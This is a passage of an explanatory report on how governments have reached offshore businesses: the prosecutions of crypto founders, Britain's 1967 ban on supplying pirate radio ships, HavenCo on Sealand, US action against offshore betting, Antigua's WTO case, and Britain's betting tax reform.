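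The minister's choice gave the United States the first trial, but South Korea can still try Kwon. Bloomberg Law's *Do Kwon Gets 15 Years for $40 Billion Terraform Fraud* (2025) reports that he still faced charges there after his American sentencing, and ForkLog reports that he could be sentenced to 40 years. Under his plea agreement, American prosecutors will not oppose a request to serve the second half of his American sentence abroad, so he could be sent to South Korea before that sentence ends.

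### Why the founders were easier to reach after the collapse

In both cases, the state that held the founder decided where to send him. South Korea could do little with its claim to Kwon, its own citizen, while he was in a Montenegrin prison, and the United States had to wait too. Neither the Bahamas nor Montenegro had much reason to protect a founder whose company had failed and who had no working business to offer. Zhao, by contrast, could bargain from Dubai while he owned a profitable exchange. Bankman-Fried and Kwon were also charged with fraud, so dual criminality was no obstacle.

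The United States had reached Kwon before the crash. In 2021 its securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), served him with subpoenas at a crypto conference in New York (Reynolds, 2022, *Appeals court orders Terraform Labs to cooperate with SEC subpoena*). The subpoenas demanded documents from Kwon and Terraform and testimony from Kwon. The SEC was investigating possible breaches of securities law, not whether TerraUSD could hold its value. The subpoenas did not allow it to detain Kwon or close his company, and he contested them.

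In February 2022 a judge ordered Kwon and Terraform to comply with the SEC's demand for documents. The company kept growing, and by May the market value of TerraUSD was about nine times what it had been a year earlier. An appeals court upheld the order on 8 June, a month after the crash. The SEC had shown that American law applied to Terraform, but it was still arguing over documents when the business collapsed.

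Kwon was also hiding evidence that authorities would have needed to act earlier. TerraUSD had already fallen below 92 cents in May 2021. He claimed that its algorithm had restored the price, but he had arranged for a trading firm to buy millions of dollars' worth of the token. Investigators found the fraud much easier to prove after the crash, when investors had lost their money and the company could no longer conceal its weakness.

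FTX likewise stopped because its customers withdrew their money. The Bahamian commission did not suspend the company's licence until the crisis was public, but it then took only two days to do so, remove the managers and get authority over the digital assets. It could act this quickly because the company was registered in the Bahamas and the local police could reach its founders. American prosecutors later secured a 25-year sentence for Bankman-Fried, but the exchange had already stopped working by the time he was arrested.

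## How Britain cut off supplies to offshore pirate radio

In the 1960s commercial radio stations broadcast pop music to Britain from ships and abandoned forts at sea. In 1967 Parliament made it a crime to staff the stations, supply them or advertise on them. Most closed, but the best known, Radio Caroline, carried on with supplies from the Netherlands. Britain was both the home state and the market state, since the stations had moved only a few miles and kept their listeners. They had no real host state beyond the countries whose flags their ships flew.

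### What a station at sea needed from land

The BBC had a legal monopoly on British radio and played much less pop music than the public wanted. *Shutting down pop stations*, from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, puts much of the blame on the Musicians' Union, which restricted the BBC's use of records to protect the jobs of live musicians.

British territorial waters then ended three miles from the coast. Grimmelmann (2012) explains in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* that the pirates thought broadcasting laws did not apply to a ship beyond that line. On the high seas, generally only the state whose flag a ship flies has jurisdiction over it. Britain therefore could not board a foreign ship just because people in Essex could hear its broadcasts.

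But the ships depended on boats from shore to bring fuel for their generators, food and water for the crew, new records, and disc jockeys. They also needed advertisers. Grimmelmann cites estimates that Caroline's southern ship earned £15,000 a week in 1965 and that its rival Radio London sold more than £1 million of advertising in 1966.

Stations on the old wartime forts were easier to prosecute, because some forts stood inside Britain's three-mile territorial limit. Roy Bates, a former army major, ran Radio Essex from the Knock John fort. In November 1966 magistrates fined him £100 for unlicensed broadcasting, and at Christmas he shut the station and moved to Roughs Tower, a fort about seven miles out. Judges decided by two to one that the Red Sands fort was in British waters, because they measured the limit from a sandbank that the sea uncovered only at low tide.

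The government tolerated the pirates until one station owner shot another dead in June 1966. It then enforced the existing law more strictly, but that law did not cover the ships.

### What the 1967 Act made an offence

The Marine, &c. Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967 became law on 14 July 1967 and took effect at midnight on 14 August. Its main sections each covered a different part of running a station, as follows.

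| Section | Offence | Who could commit it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broadcasting from a ship or aircraft | Anyone in British waters, or on a British-registered ship anywhere |
| 2 | Broadcasting from a fort or other structure | Anyone in British waters |
| 3 | Operating a transmitter on a foreign ship, or on a structure, on the high seas | British nationals |
| 4 | Providing a ship, equipment, repairs, food, fuel, transport or crew | Anyone acting in Britain, in its waters or on a British ship, and British nationals on the high seas |
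| 5 | Supplying records, writing music for broadcast, presenting programmes, advertising, or publishing programme times | The same people as in section 4 |

Magistrates could impose up to three months in prison and a £400 fine, and a higher court could impose up to two years and an unlimited fine. Directors who had agreed to a company's offence, or let it happen through neglect, were also guilty. Suppliers broke the law only if they knew or had good reason to believe that the ship was for pirate broadcasting. Section 7 protected boatmen who rescued a ship in distress or brought a doctor to someone on board.

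Suppose a ship registered in Panama anchors five miles off Essex with a Dutch captain and a British disc jockey. Each time the disc jockey goes on air, he commits an offence but the captain does not. A boatman who supplies the ship with diesel commits an offence if he brings it from Harwich, but not if he brings it from Rotterdam and stays out of British waters. A manager in London who hires the Rotterdam boatman is still guilty, because the Act also punished anyone in Britain who arranged for someone abroad to do what would have been a crime at home.

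The Act went further on advertising, which it treated as taking place wherever people received the broadcast. A Dutch brewer who bought airtime in Amsterdam was therefore advertising illegally in Britain if British listeners heard the advertisement. A brewer who paid to reach British drinkers probably sold beer in Britain, so he had business there to lose. The pirates relied on advertising for income, much as offshore bookmakers later relied on card payments, which the United States tried to block.

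The Act relied on punishing people in Britain who dealt with the stations. Goldsmith would later recommend the same approach to offshore websites. The Act did not make listening an offence or give anyone the power to seize a foreign ship on the high seas.

### The European agreement and the Dutch gap

Ministers knew before the Act passed that it would not cover a station run by foreigners and supplied entirely from abroad. In April 1967 Radio Caroline's staff cut away the control tower on Roughs Tower to make room for helicopters. Grimmelmann writes that Caroline appeared to be preparing a depot there, stocked from the Netherlands, to supply its ships.

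The Council of Europe's *European Agreement for the Prevention of Broadcasts* (1965) was meant to close this gap. Each member state promised to punish anyone who set up or ran an offshore station, and anyone who knowingly helped one. Help included equipment, repairs, supplies, transport, programme material and advertising services. Each state had to prosecute its own nationals, and foreigners who helped from its territory. The agreement applied to ships and aircraft, and states could choose to apply it to platforms on the seabed too. It did not let one state board another's ships.

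The countries around the North Sea joined the agreement one at a time, which left pirate ships a lawful source of supplies within easy reach. The agreement came into force on 19 October 1967, two months after the British Act, once Denmark, Sweden and Belgium had ratified it. Ireland passed its own *Broadcasting (Offences) Act, 1968* the following August. By September 1974 eleven states belonged, including Britain and the Netherlands. Boats could therefore still supply the pirates from Dutch ports for the first seven years after the British Act.

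### Which stations closed

Radio London, Radio Scotland and Radio 270 closed on 14 August 1967, the last day on which British firms could legally advertise with them. Radio 390, on the Red Sands fort, had stopped in July after losing in court. Grimmelmann notes that the Act drove most of the pirates off the air but did not eliminate them. Caroline had started in March 1964, so enforcement against the stations that closed took at most about three and a half years, most of which passed before Parliament acted.

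Caroline's two ships carried on, one off Essex and the other near the Isle of Man, and Dutch boats brought them supplies. In March 1968 the Dutch company that serviced the ships towed both to Amsterdam because Caroline had not paid its bills. The Act probably contributed to the unpaid bills, since British firms could no longer lawfully advertise on Caroline, which still had to pay for supplies from across the North Sea.

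Caroline returned to the air in the 1970s off the Dutch coast. When the Dutch ban took effect at the start of September 1974, the large stations that served Dutch listeners, Veronica and Radio Northsea International, went off the air. Caroline moved back towards England and kept broadcasting. By then neither Britain nor the Netherlands allowed anyone to supply it, but a station could survive if it could run on little money and find boatmen willing to break the law. The bans worked much better against businesses that depended on large, visible advertisers.

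The BBC launched Radio 1, a national pop station, on 30 September 1967 and hired several of the pirates' disc jockeys. Radio 1 began too late to explain why the pirates closed in August. It also did not help their advertisers, because the BBC carried no advertising and Britain had no licensed commercial radio on land until 1973. But it gave listeners a legal way to hear much of the same music, which probably made the ban easier for the government to defend and reduced Caroline's audience. The ban and Radio 1 arrived within seven weeks of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

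### When governments used force

The Dutch used force against an offshore station before Britain passed its Act. In 1964 a company broadcast television and radio from REM Island, a platform it had built off the Dutch coast. Parliament extended Dutch law to structures on the seabed there, and in December police landed on the platform and shut the station down. The platform was easier to act against than a ship because it flew no country's flag, so no other government had an obvious right to object.

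Britain faced a similar choice over Roughs Tower. Bates had driven off Caroline's men with petrol bombs and held the fort alone. The Postmaster General wanted it destroyed at once. The Ministry of Defence was willing to make it uninhabitable, but only if somebody else removed the occupants first. In August 1967 officials offered Bates £5,000 to leave and had marines ready to move in after him. He asked for £90,000, and on 2 September he declared the fort an independent state, the Principality of Sealand.

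The following year Bates's son fired a pistol across the bow of a ship that was servicing a nearby buoy. Prosecutors charged father and son with firearms offences, but in October 1968 an English court held that it had no jurisdiction over the fort. Officials met two weeks later and concluded that Bates was "doing no actual harm" and that neither force nor a special law was justified. According to Grimmelmann, they left him alone because they had little to gain from evicting him, though the navy had drawn up plans to do it.

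The United States acted faster in 1987, when a Honduran-flagged ship, the *Sarah*, began broadcasting four and a half miles off Long Island. The Coast Guard and the communications regulator arrested its operator, Allan Weiner, after five days. He tried again in 1988 under a Sealand flag, and the government obtained and served a restraining order within three days of his first broadcast. Weiner had registered the ship in Maine to get it out of Boston harbour, and a judge held that this made it an American vessel.

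Caroline stayed on the air off England through most of the 1980s. In October 1987 Britain extended its territorial waters from three miles to twelve, which pushed the pirates further out and put Sealand inside the new limit. In August 1989 Dutch officials, accompanied by British ones, boarded Caroline's ship in international waters and removed its broadcasting equipment. The station was back on the air within weeks, at lower power.

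The Broadcasting Act 1990 then gave British officers clear powers to board pirate ships. It added sections to the Marine, &c., Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967 that let a minister designate areas of the high seas where a foreign ship committed an offence if people in Britain could receive its broadcasts. With the minister's written permission, police, naval and customs officers could use reasonable force to board the ship, seize it and arrest people. The 1990 Act also made it an offence to manage or finance a pirate station from Britain.

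The new offence did not apply to broadcasts authorised under another country's law. A genuine broadcasting licence from a host state would therefore have protected a ship, but foreign registration alone would not. Britain took these powers 23 years after it banned supplies, when few stations were left.

### Why HavenCo failed on Sealand

HavenCo, the hosting venture that Goldsmith and Wu cited, set up on Sealand in 2000. Its founders, the American programmers Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, planned to store data there that other countries prohibited. They had first considered Anguilla, a Caribbean island where Hastings had worked on gambling sites, but Anguilla banned pornography and gambling, and a court there could close a company.

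Sealand's appeal was its claim to be a state. Its supporters argued that other governments had recognised it by stamping its passports or, in Germany's case, by sending a diplomat there in 1978 when Bates was holding a German lawyer prisoner. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV* calls this "gotcha" recognition, because those governments generally denied that they had meant to recognise Sealand. Britain had claimed jurisdiction over the fort since 1987. HavenCo's business plan included a fallback of accepting British law and operating as an ordinary British data centre.

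Britain never forced HavenCo to close. The company predicted that its annual revenue could reach $65 million by the end of its third year, but it attracted about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. Its cable link to England was late, and then the company providing the service went bankrupt, which cut the connection for two months. The satellite link that HavenCo used instead was about as fast as a good home connection. When attackers flooded the network with traffic, its customers' sites could be unreachable for days.

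HavenCo also owed large payments to the Bates family, who owned its only premises. The family and Lackey fell out in 2002 over his plan to stream films from Sealand. The Bateses refused because they feared the United States would press Britain to act against them. That November they agreed to take over the company and settle its debts. Lackey said they broke the agreement within days, shut him out, kept his computers and owed him $220,000. Michael Bates, Roy's son, disputed this and said that he too had put a great deal into HavenCo and received almost nothing.

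Whoever was right, Sealand had no independent court to hear Lackey's case, and he had built the business on the idea that outside courts had no authority there. Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed because it had too little law rather than too much. The evidence supports him on the ownership dispute, but the shortage of customers and the poor connection would have hurt the company under any legal system.

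This report counts HavenCo as a firm that Britain did not reach, although it had already lost the film business because of fear of Britain. While the Bateses controlled it, HavenCo adopted a policy banning any use contrary to international law or custom.

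## How the United States fought offshore betting, and Antigua's answer at the WTO

From 1998 the United States prosecuted people who took bets from Americans while operating in countries where bookmaking was legal. In 2006 it also acted against the companies that processed bettors' payments, much as Britain had acted against the boatmen and advertisers who served pirate radio. The large betting companies listed on the London Stock Exchange then gave up their American customers, while some private companies stayed and took over the business. Antigua, a Caribbean country where betting companies were based, won a case against the American laws at the World Trade Organization (WTO), but the United States did not change them.

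### Jay Cohen's return from Antigua

In 1996 Jay Cohen left his job at a San Francisco trading firm and moved to Antigua, where he and his partners, all Americans, opened a bookmaker called the World Sports Exchange. It advertised across the United States and took bets on American sports by telephone and internet. A new customer wired at least $300 to Antigua and then bet from that balance. Over one fifteen-month period, Americans sent the company about $5.3 million, according to the federal appeals court ruling in his case, *United States of America, Appellee, v. Jay Cohen, Defendant-appellant* (2d Cir. 2001).

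Prosecutors relied on the Wire Act of 1961, which forbids bookmakers to use telephone lines or similar links to take sports bets across state or national borders. Their jurisdiction therefore rested on the message between the customer and the bookmaker, which had one end in the United States. From October 1997, FBI agents in New York opened accounts with the company and placed bets.

On 4 March 1998, prosecutors announced charges against Cohen and 13 others, according to Today's *Americans stranded in paradise*. Two weeks later, an employee in Antigua still accepted a bet from an undercover agent in New York. Salon (2000) reports that prosecutors eventually charged 21 people from nine betting sites, and that Cohen was the only partner in his company who returned to face trial.

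Cohen argued that his customers sent only information over the wires, not bets, and that the company used this information to place bets in Antigua from money that was already there. The Wire Act allows people to send betting information between two places where betting is legal. But New York's constitution prohibited bookmaking, so the exception did not apply, regardless of Antigua's law. The judges also saw no real difference between asking for a bet and placing one, so if a customer in New York requested a bet and someone in Antigua accepted it, the two had transmitted a bet.

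A jury convicted Cohen on all eight counts in February 2000. The judge sentenced him to 21 months in prison and fined him $5,000 (Goss 2001, *Jay Cohen's Brave New World*). The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in June 2002 (Zagaris 2002, *U.S. Supreme Court Declines to Review Conviction of Jay Cohen*).

The United States had reached little more than one man who chose to come back. His partners stayed in Antigua and ran the company, and Today reported that its business was booming. Prosecutors had more success against people who worked for Antiguan bookmakers from inside the United States. In *United States v. Lyons* (2014), the First Circuit upheld the convictions of people who had worked for one such bookmaker, Sports Off Shore. They argued that American law did not apply to conduct abroad, but the court held that the statute expressly covered foreign communications, according to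 Orrick's *Wire Fraud Statute Reaches Communications Between U.S. and Non-U.S. Actors* (2014).

### The arrest of BetonSports' chief executive

Gary Kaplan ran a betting business in New York City until police arrested him on state gambling charges in May 1993. He moved it to Florida and later to Costa Rica, where it grew into BetonSports, a company whose shares traded in London. The Department of Justice's *Eleven Individuals and Four Corporations Indicted on Racketeering, Conspiracy and Fraud Charges* (2006) summarises the indictment, which gives this history and alleges that Kaplan failed to pay federal betting taxes on more than $3.3 billion of American bets.

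A grand jury in Missouri returned the indictment on 1 June 2006, but the authorities kept it secret for more than six weeks. On 16 July FBI agents arrested David Carruthers, the British chief executive of BetonSports, in Dallas, where he was changing planes on his way from Britain to Costa Rica. Like Lieutenant Demons of the *Lotus*, he had entered the territory of the state that wanted him, though he had not negotiated his arrival as Zhao had. Gambling and the Law's *Go Directly to Jail* attributes his route through Texas to a belief that foreign licences and a London listing put him beyond American gambling law.

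Prosecutors combined his arrest with other measures. A federal judge ordered BetonSports to stop taking sports bets from Americans, and the government asked the court to make the company return their balances. The FBI told four telephone companies to cut off its lines. The government also sought forfeiture of $4.5 billion from Kaplan and the other defendants. BetonSports' shares fell 15 per cent on the first trading day after the arrest, and its rivals Sportingbet and PartyGaming were down 19 per cent and 11 per cent the next morning.

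The board dismissed Carruthers while he was in a Texas jail, as The New York Sun's *Gambling Chief Fired After Texas Arrest* reports. On 10 August the company announced that it would close most of its operations, dismiss 800 employees and concentrate on bettors in Asia. About thirteen years had passed since Kaplan's arrest in New York, but BetonSports gave up its American business within four weeks after the indictment became public.

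Kaplan stayed in Costa Rica at first. Police in the Dominican Republic arrested him in March 2007, and he later pleaded guilty and received a 51-month sentence, according to Everything-PR's *David Carruthers After BetonSports*. Carruthers pleaded guilty to racketeering conspiracy and received 33 months.

The arrest frightened the industry, and organisers cancelled an online gambling conference within days, according to eWeek's *Online Gambling Conference Shuts Down After Arrests* (2006). But that August, Gambling and the Law reported no sign of major cutbacks by other operators. Their executives could avoid arrest by staying out of the United States, and poker companies could argue that the Wire Act covered only betting on sport.

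### How the 2006 law went after payments

On 13 October 2006 President George W. Bush signed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which made it a crime for a gambling business to knowingly accept cards, transfers or cheques for bets that were already illegal under federal or state law. The Act also required regulators to write rules for how banks and card networks would identify and block such payments. Those rules became binding only in June 2010. The Act did not make it a federal crime to place a bet, just as Britain's ban on pirate radio did not punish listeners.

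The law was effective against listed companies years before banks had to comply with it. PartyGaming, a poker company in Gibraltar, earned about three-quarters of its revenue from Americans. Its shares lost more than half their value on 2 October 2006, the first trading day after Congress passed the bill, and the company stopped accepting American players when Bush signed it. By then, the United States had not arrested anyone at PartyGaming or seized its money. In December 2008 one of its founders, Anurag Dikshit, flew to New York to plead guilty and agreed to forfeit $300 million. In April 2009 the company agreed to pay $105 million in return for prosecutors' promise not to charge it.

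Other companies still depended on firms that could move money for them. NETeller, a London-listed company on the Isle of Man, offered an electronic wallet. A bettor in Ohio could transfer $100 from his bank to NETeller and then send it to a bookmaker, and his bank would see only the first payment. In January 2007 FBI agents arrested NETeller's founders, Stephen Lawrence and John Lefebvre, one in the US Virgin Islands and the other in California. Both were Canadians who no longer ran the company.

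NETeller left the American market within days of its founders' arrests, and many betting sites lost an intermediary they had shared. That July the company agreed to forfeit $136 million, and the founders, who had pleaded guilty, agreed to forfeit $100 million between them.

### The case against PokerStars

PokerStars, a private company on the Isle of Man, and its rivals Full Tilt Poker and Absolute Poker kept their American players after PartyGaming left. On 15 April 2011 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged the founders of all three companies and several people who had processed payments for them. The prosecutors also seized five internet domain names, obtained orders against more than 75 bank accounts, and sued for at least $3 billion.

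According to the indictment, the companies had responded to the payments law by deceiving banks. Card networks give each type of merchant a code, so that banks can refuse payments marked as gambling. Prosecutors said that the poker companies' processors had created sham online shops, claiming to sell goods such as jewellery and golf balls, so that players' deposits would look like purchases. Prosecutors could therefore charge bank fraud as well as gambling offences. The fraud charge probably helped them abroad, because fraud is a crime almost everywhere, whereas online poker was legal on the Isle of Man.

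Visitors to the seized web addresses found a notice from the FBI. Within days prosecutors let PokerStars and Full Tilt use their addresses again to repay American players, but both had to bar Americans from playing for money. PokerStars repaid its customers, but Full Tilt could not because it did not have enough money.

In July 2012 PokerStars settled without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to forfeit $547 million to the United States and to repay $184 million to Full Tilt's foreign customers. It also acquired Full Tilt's business. The government used part of the forfeited money to compensate Full Tilt's American players. PokerStars kept operating in other countries, and in 2015, under new owners, it obtained a licence in New Jersey.

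PokerStars' founder, Isai Scheinberg, stayed out of American custody until January 2020, almost nine years after he was charged. He pleaded guilty to running an illegal gambling business, and a judge fined him $30,000 and did not send him back to jail. Prosecutors had gotten results against the company much sooner, because they could seize its main internet address and disrupt its payments without having him in court.

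### Why listed companies left first

Several offshore companies had listed in London in the years before 2006 while earning much of their revenue from American gamblers, the Mail & Guardian reported when Carruthers was arrested. A London listing therefore did not deter them from serving Americans, though it made them stop quickly once the legal risk became clear.

Shareholders in the listed companies could sell at once, long before any court ruled. A listed company also had to publish where its revenue came from, which would have helped prosecutors, and it needed banks, auditors and investment funds that did business in New York. The owners of a private company had no share price to protect and could accept more risk for the profit. The payments law increased that profit by driving away their largest competitors. PokerStars kept its American business for about four and a half years after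 the law took effect.

BetonSports does not fit this pattern neatly, because it was a listed company but left only after prosecutors had charged it and arrested its chief executive. Before October 2006, PartyGaming and the other poker companies could also tell themselves that their business was lawful, but a sports bookmaker could hardly do so after Cohen's conviction. A new law together with a listing seems to explain the timing better than the listing alone.

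### How much Americans still bet with unlicensed sites

The most widely used estimate of illegal sports betting comes from the American Gaming Association (AGA), the trade body for licensed casinos and betting companies. In August 2025 it put the total at about $84 billion a year, compared with $172.1 billion bet with licensed operators in the twelve months to June, according to Legal Sports Report's *Illegal Sports Betting Share Falling As Legal Market Grows*. The illegal share had fallen from 40 per cent in 2022 to about a third, although the amount bet illegally had grown by roughly $20 billion.

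The $84 billion covers local bookmakers as well as offshore websites, so it is best read as an upper limit for offshore sports betting on the AGA's own assumptions. A much larger AGA figure, $673.6 billion, also includes online games and unregulated gaming machines. The FBI (2025) repeated the larger figure in a warning about illegal betting, but credited it to the AGA and gave no estimate of its own.

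The AGA's members compete with offshore sites and want governments to act against them. In *Protecting the Legal Gaming Ecosystem*, AGA president Miller (2026) asked lawmakers to protect licensed gambling from illegal operators and from prediction markets. *Completely Made Up Numbers*, an article critical of the estimate, points out that offshore operators do not share their data and that the industry uses the size of the black market to lobby for more legal betting. Britain's Gambling Commission, a regulator with no such commercial interest, also concluded in *Illegal online gambling* (2025) that every method of measuring an illegal market has limitations.

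Even if the AGA's figure is twice the true one, Americans still bet tens of billions of dollars a year outside the licensed market, so Kerr had reason to list online gambling among the activities that national law had failed to control. Legal competition has probably done more than prosecutions to reduce the illegal share. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that had stopped most states from allowing sports betting, and many states have since licensed it. Their licences, like those Britain later required of offshore firms, depend on where the customer is.

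### What Antigua argued at the WTO

Antigua and Barbuda, with about 80,000 people, had encouraged online betting to reduce its dependence on tourism. In March 2003 it complained to the WTO that American law kept its bookmakers out of the United States. *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, by the US trade representative's office (USTR), is a chronology of the case, known as DS285.

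Under the WTO's agreement on services, each member lists the types of service it will open to foreign suppliers. The American list included "other recreational services (except sporting)". The United States denied that this covered gambling, but a WTO panel ruled in November 2004 that it did, and the Appellate Body, which hears appeals, agreed in April 2005. Under these rulings, the United States had promised to let foreign companies supply gambling across its border, and the Wire Act and two other federal laws broke that promise.

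A member may break such a promise if this is necessary to protect public morals or public order. The panel rejected this defence because the United States had refused to discuss less restrictive measures with Antigua, according to Our World Is Not for Sale, a campaign group. The Appellate Body reversed that part of the ruling and accepted that the three laws were necessary.

But a member that relies on the exception must also avoid unjustified discrimination, and the United States lost on this point because it had not shown that its bans applied equally to American and foreign companies. The Interstate Horseracing Act appeared to let American companies take bets on horse races across state lines. A bettor in New Jersey might be able to bet online on a Kentucky race with an American company, while an Antiguan company that accepted the same bet risked prosecution.

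The United States had until 3 April 2006 to comply. It could have closed remote betting on horses to everyone, opened it to foreigners, or opened its whole market. It did none of these. Its agents arrested Carruthers three months after the deadline, and Congress passed the payments law at the end of September. In March 2007 a second panel found that the United States had failed to comply.

### From $3.4 billion to $21 million

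The WTO can let a winning country suspend some of its obligations to the losing one, up to the value of the trade the winner has lost, but it cannot fine a member or make it change its law. Antigua asked to suspend obligations worth $3.443 billion a year. The United States thought Antigua had lost only about $500,000, according to the Poker Players Alliance's *WTO Clears $21M in Sanctions Vs. US* (2007). Three arbitrators settled the amount and explained their calculation in the WTO's *United States* (2007).

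The arbitrators first had to imagine what the United States would have done to comply. Antigua assumed that the United States would have opened its entire online gambling market and allowed payments and advertisements. The United States assumed that it would have opened only betting on horses. Two of the arbitrators chose the American version because they thought it unreasonable to expect a complete opening from a government that had defended its restrictions on moral grounds throughout the case, with partial success.

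The third arbitrator disagreed because other WTO members had opened their markets to online gambling, although they presumably cared about public morals too, and because the United States had not explained why betting on horses was safer than other gambling. *Some Comments the US-Antigua Gambling Arbitration* (2008), a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, described the majority's approach as new. Its author could not recall earlier arbitrators weighing the losing government's policy aims in this way.

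The arbitrators then needed to know how much Antigua had earned from Americans. The regional central bank had not recorded the industry's revenue, and the companies did not have to report it. The arbitrators described themselves as "on shaky grounds solidly laid by the parties". They made two estimates and applied the same adjustments to each.

| Step | Estimate from revenue | Estimate from jobs |
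|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss of American business, 2002–2006 | $304 million | $196 million |
| After removing business lost to regional competitors | $164 million | $128 million |
| Share from horse racing (11%) | $18 million | $14 million |
| After allowing for growth in American demand (5% a year) | $23 million | $18 million |

The revenue estimate used a consultancy's figures for Antigua's online gambling industry and assumed that 80 per cent of the money came from Americans. The other estimate multiplied the number of jobs Antigua had lost by the revenue per employee at listed gambling companies, about $446,000 a year, and assumed the same American share. The two final figures averaged $20.5 million, which the arbitrators rounded up to $21 million.

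The horse-racing assumption reduced the award to about a ninth of what it would otherwise have been. Without it, the same method would have given an average of about $146 million before any growth in demand, still only 4 per cent of Antigua's claim. Most of the gap between the claim and the award came from the size of the claim, which was about five times Antigua's whole economy in 2001.

The adjustment for competition also helps to show what American enforcement achieved, because much of the business Antigua lost had probably moved to other host states instead of stopping. By the American account, Antigua's share of the world's online gambling fell from about 50 per cent in 2001 to 7 per cent in 2006. Over those years revenue grew in Costa Rica, Curaçao and the Mohawk territory of Kahnawake in Canada, which all faced the same American laws.

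### Antigua's right to suspend American copyrights

A country that wins a WTO case should normally retaliate first in the same sector, then in other services, and only then under another agreement. The WTO arbitrators calculated that Antigua bought about $102 million of services a year from the United States, so it could have recovered $21 million by restricting those purchases. But Antigua would have had to restrict transport, insurance or telecommunications that its own people and hotels needed, and its entire trade with the United States made up less than 0.02 per cent of American exports. The arbitrators therefore allowed Antigua to suspend its duty to protect American intellectual property, such as copyrights and trademarks.

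Antigua waited five years before asking the WTO for formal permission to retaliate, and received it on 28 January 2013 (Raja, *DSB authorizes Antigua sanctions in US gambling dispute*). At the WTO meeting, Antigua said the United States had never sent it a settlement proposal, and it rejected the American description of its plans as piracy (Intellectual Property Watch, *Antigua To Retaliate Against US By Suspending IP Rights Protection*, 2013). Soon afterwards, Antigua's lawyer said he had heard more from American negotiators in two weeks than in the previous ten years (infojustice).

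The talks produced no settlement, and Intellectual Property Watch's *Bark But No Bite* (2014) reported in June that Antigua had still not used the permission. Hamann, writing soon after the 2007 award, expected this type of retaliation to improve compliance because it threatened developed countries. The threat seems to have gained Antigua some attention but did not seem to change American law.

Antigua would have found the permission difficult to use. Suppose it let a local website sell American films without paying the studios, and each copy counted as $10 of lost revenue. The limit of $21 million would allow 2.1 million copies a year, far more than Antigua's 80,000 people would buy. To sell the rest, the website would need foreign customers, but other countries would still have to protect the studios' copyrights within their borders. Antigua's bookmakers had the same problem, since their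 business was legal at home but illegal where most of their customers lived. Antigua also depended on American tourists and suppliers, and may have feared damaging those relationships.

### What the victory was worth

WTO rules let a member withdraw a promise to open a market if it compensates the members harmed by the withdrawal, and the United States used this procedure to withdraw its promise on gambling. On 17 December 2007, four days before the arbitrators issued their award, it announced an agreement with Canada, the European Union and Japan. As compensation, it promised them continued access to its markets for warehousing, technical testing, research and development, and outbound international letters, according to USTR (2007).

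Antigua did not join the agreement and had 45 days to seek arbitration over the compensation, as USTR explained. It had little use for a promise about warehousing. When the award came out, the American government urged Antigua not to retaliate during the withdrawal, according to Agence France-Presse's *US urges Antigua to delay WTO sanctions on Internet gambling* (2007). The larger members were thus compensated for a market that Antigua had brought a WTO case to open, while Antigua got a right to retaliate that it has found hard to use.

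USTR still listed the dispute as pending in March 2026. Palmedo wrote some years after the ruling that the United States had paid no compensation and had not changed its law, and that Antigua put its losses at more than $250 million. That is roughly twelve times the $21 million that the arbitrators set as the annual limit on Antigua's retaliation. They did not order the United States to pay anything, although the $21 million is often described as an annual debt.

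Antigua went to the WTO to protect its online gambling industry, but most of that industry had gone by the time the country received permission to retaliate. The government said that online gambling had once employed more than 4,000 people, about 5 per cent of the population, and that by 2013 it employed fewer than 500, according to Managing IP's *WTO agrees Antigua and Barbuda can ignore US IP rights*. Antigua had a reason to make the loss look large, but the arbitrators' estimates also show a steep decline.

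Antigua might have a stronger case if it brought a new complaint today. The United States told the WTO that remote gambling carried dangers that regulation could not remove, but many American states now regulate and tax online sports betting, which would weaken the public-morals defence. The United States could reply that it has withdrawn its promise to open the market, and Antigua would still have no practical way to make it comply.

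## How Britain licensed offshore betting firms by where the customer is

British bookmakers began moving their telephone and internet betting abroad in 1999 to avoid betting duty. Britain first cut the tax, which brought the largest firms back for about eight years. When they left again, Britain based its rules on the customer's location instead of the firm's, and most of the market came under British licences without the firms having to move back. Britain had an easier task than the United States did with offshore betting, because it wanted to tax and supervise the firms, not close them.

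### The first move to Gibraltar and the tax cut of 2001

Britain had taxed betting stakes since 1966. By 2001 the duty was 6.75 per cent, and bookmakers deducted 9 per cent from their customers to cover the duty, a levy for horse racing and some administrative costs. A bookmaker abroad owed no duty, even if all its customers were British.

In May 1999 Victor Chandler, a large independent bookmaker, announced that it was setting up in Gibraltar, a British territory on the southern coast of Spain. *A Policy Response to the E-Commerce Revolution* (Paton, Siegel and Vaughan Williams, 2001) reported that the firm charged customers 3 per cent instead of 9, and that competition soon forced many online firms to drop the charge. The three biggest chains, Ladbrokes, William Hill and Coral, then opened their own offshore operations. Marketing Week's *The new Las Vegas* reported that firms in Gibraltar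 paid 0.5 per cent in tax.

The government lost little money at first. The National Audit Office's *Gambling Duties* (2005) gives an estimate from 2000 that the loss was £15 million to £20 million a year, when betting duty raised almost £500 million. But Customs predicted that between a third and a half of the British betting market would go offshore if nothing changed. In his March 2001 Budget, the chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced that he would replace the duty on stakes with a 15 per cent tax on bookmakers' gross profits, meaning stakes minus winnings. The largest bookmakers promised to return and moved so quickly that the government brought the change forward by three months, to 6 October 2001, according to HM Treasury's *Betting Tax to be Scrapped Early* (2001).

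The National Audit Office calculated that under the old system, customers paid £1,090 to place £1,000 of bets, and £73.58 of that went to Customs. Under the new system they paid £1,000. If the bookmaker paid out £920 in winnings, it owed £12 in duty on its gross profit of £80.

The three big chains brought their offshore businesses home, although some smaller firms stayed offshore. Revenue from betting duty fell from £487 million in 2000–01 to £304 million in 2002–03, then recovered to £383 million the following year. Customs thought it would have lost more by keeping the old tax, which is plausible but impossible to check. The amount staked more than quadrupled in three years, to £32.2 billion. That growth exaggerates the reform's success, because much of it came from new gaming machines in betting shops, on which customers staked large sums at very low profit margins. But Paton, Siegel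 and Vaughan Williams (2004), in *Taxation and the Demand for Gambling*, found that demand was highly sensitive to the tax rate and that the cut led to a large increase in betting with firms in Britain.

### Why the bookmakers left again in 2009

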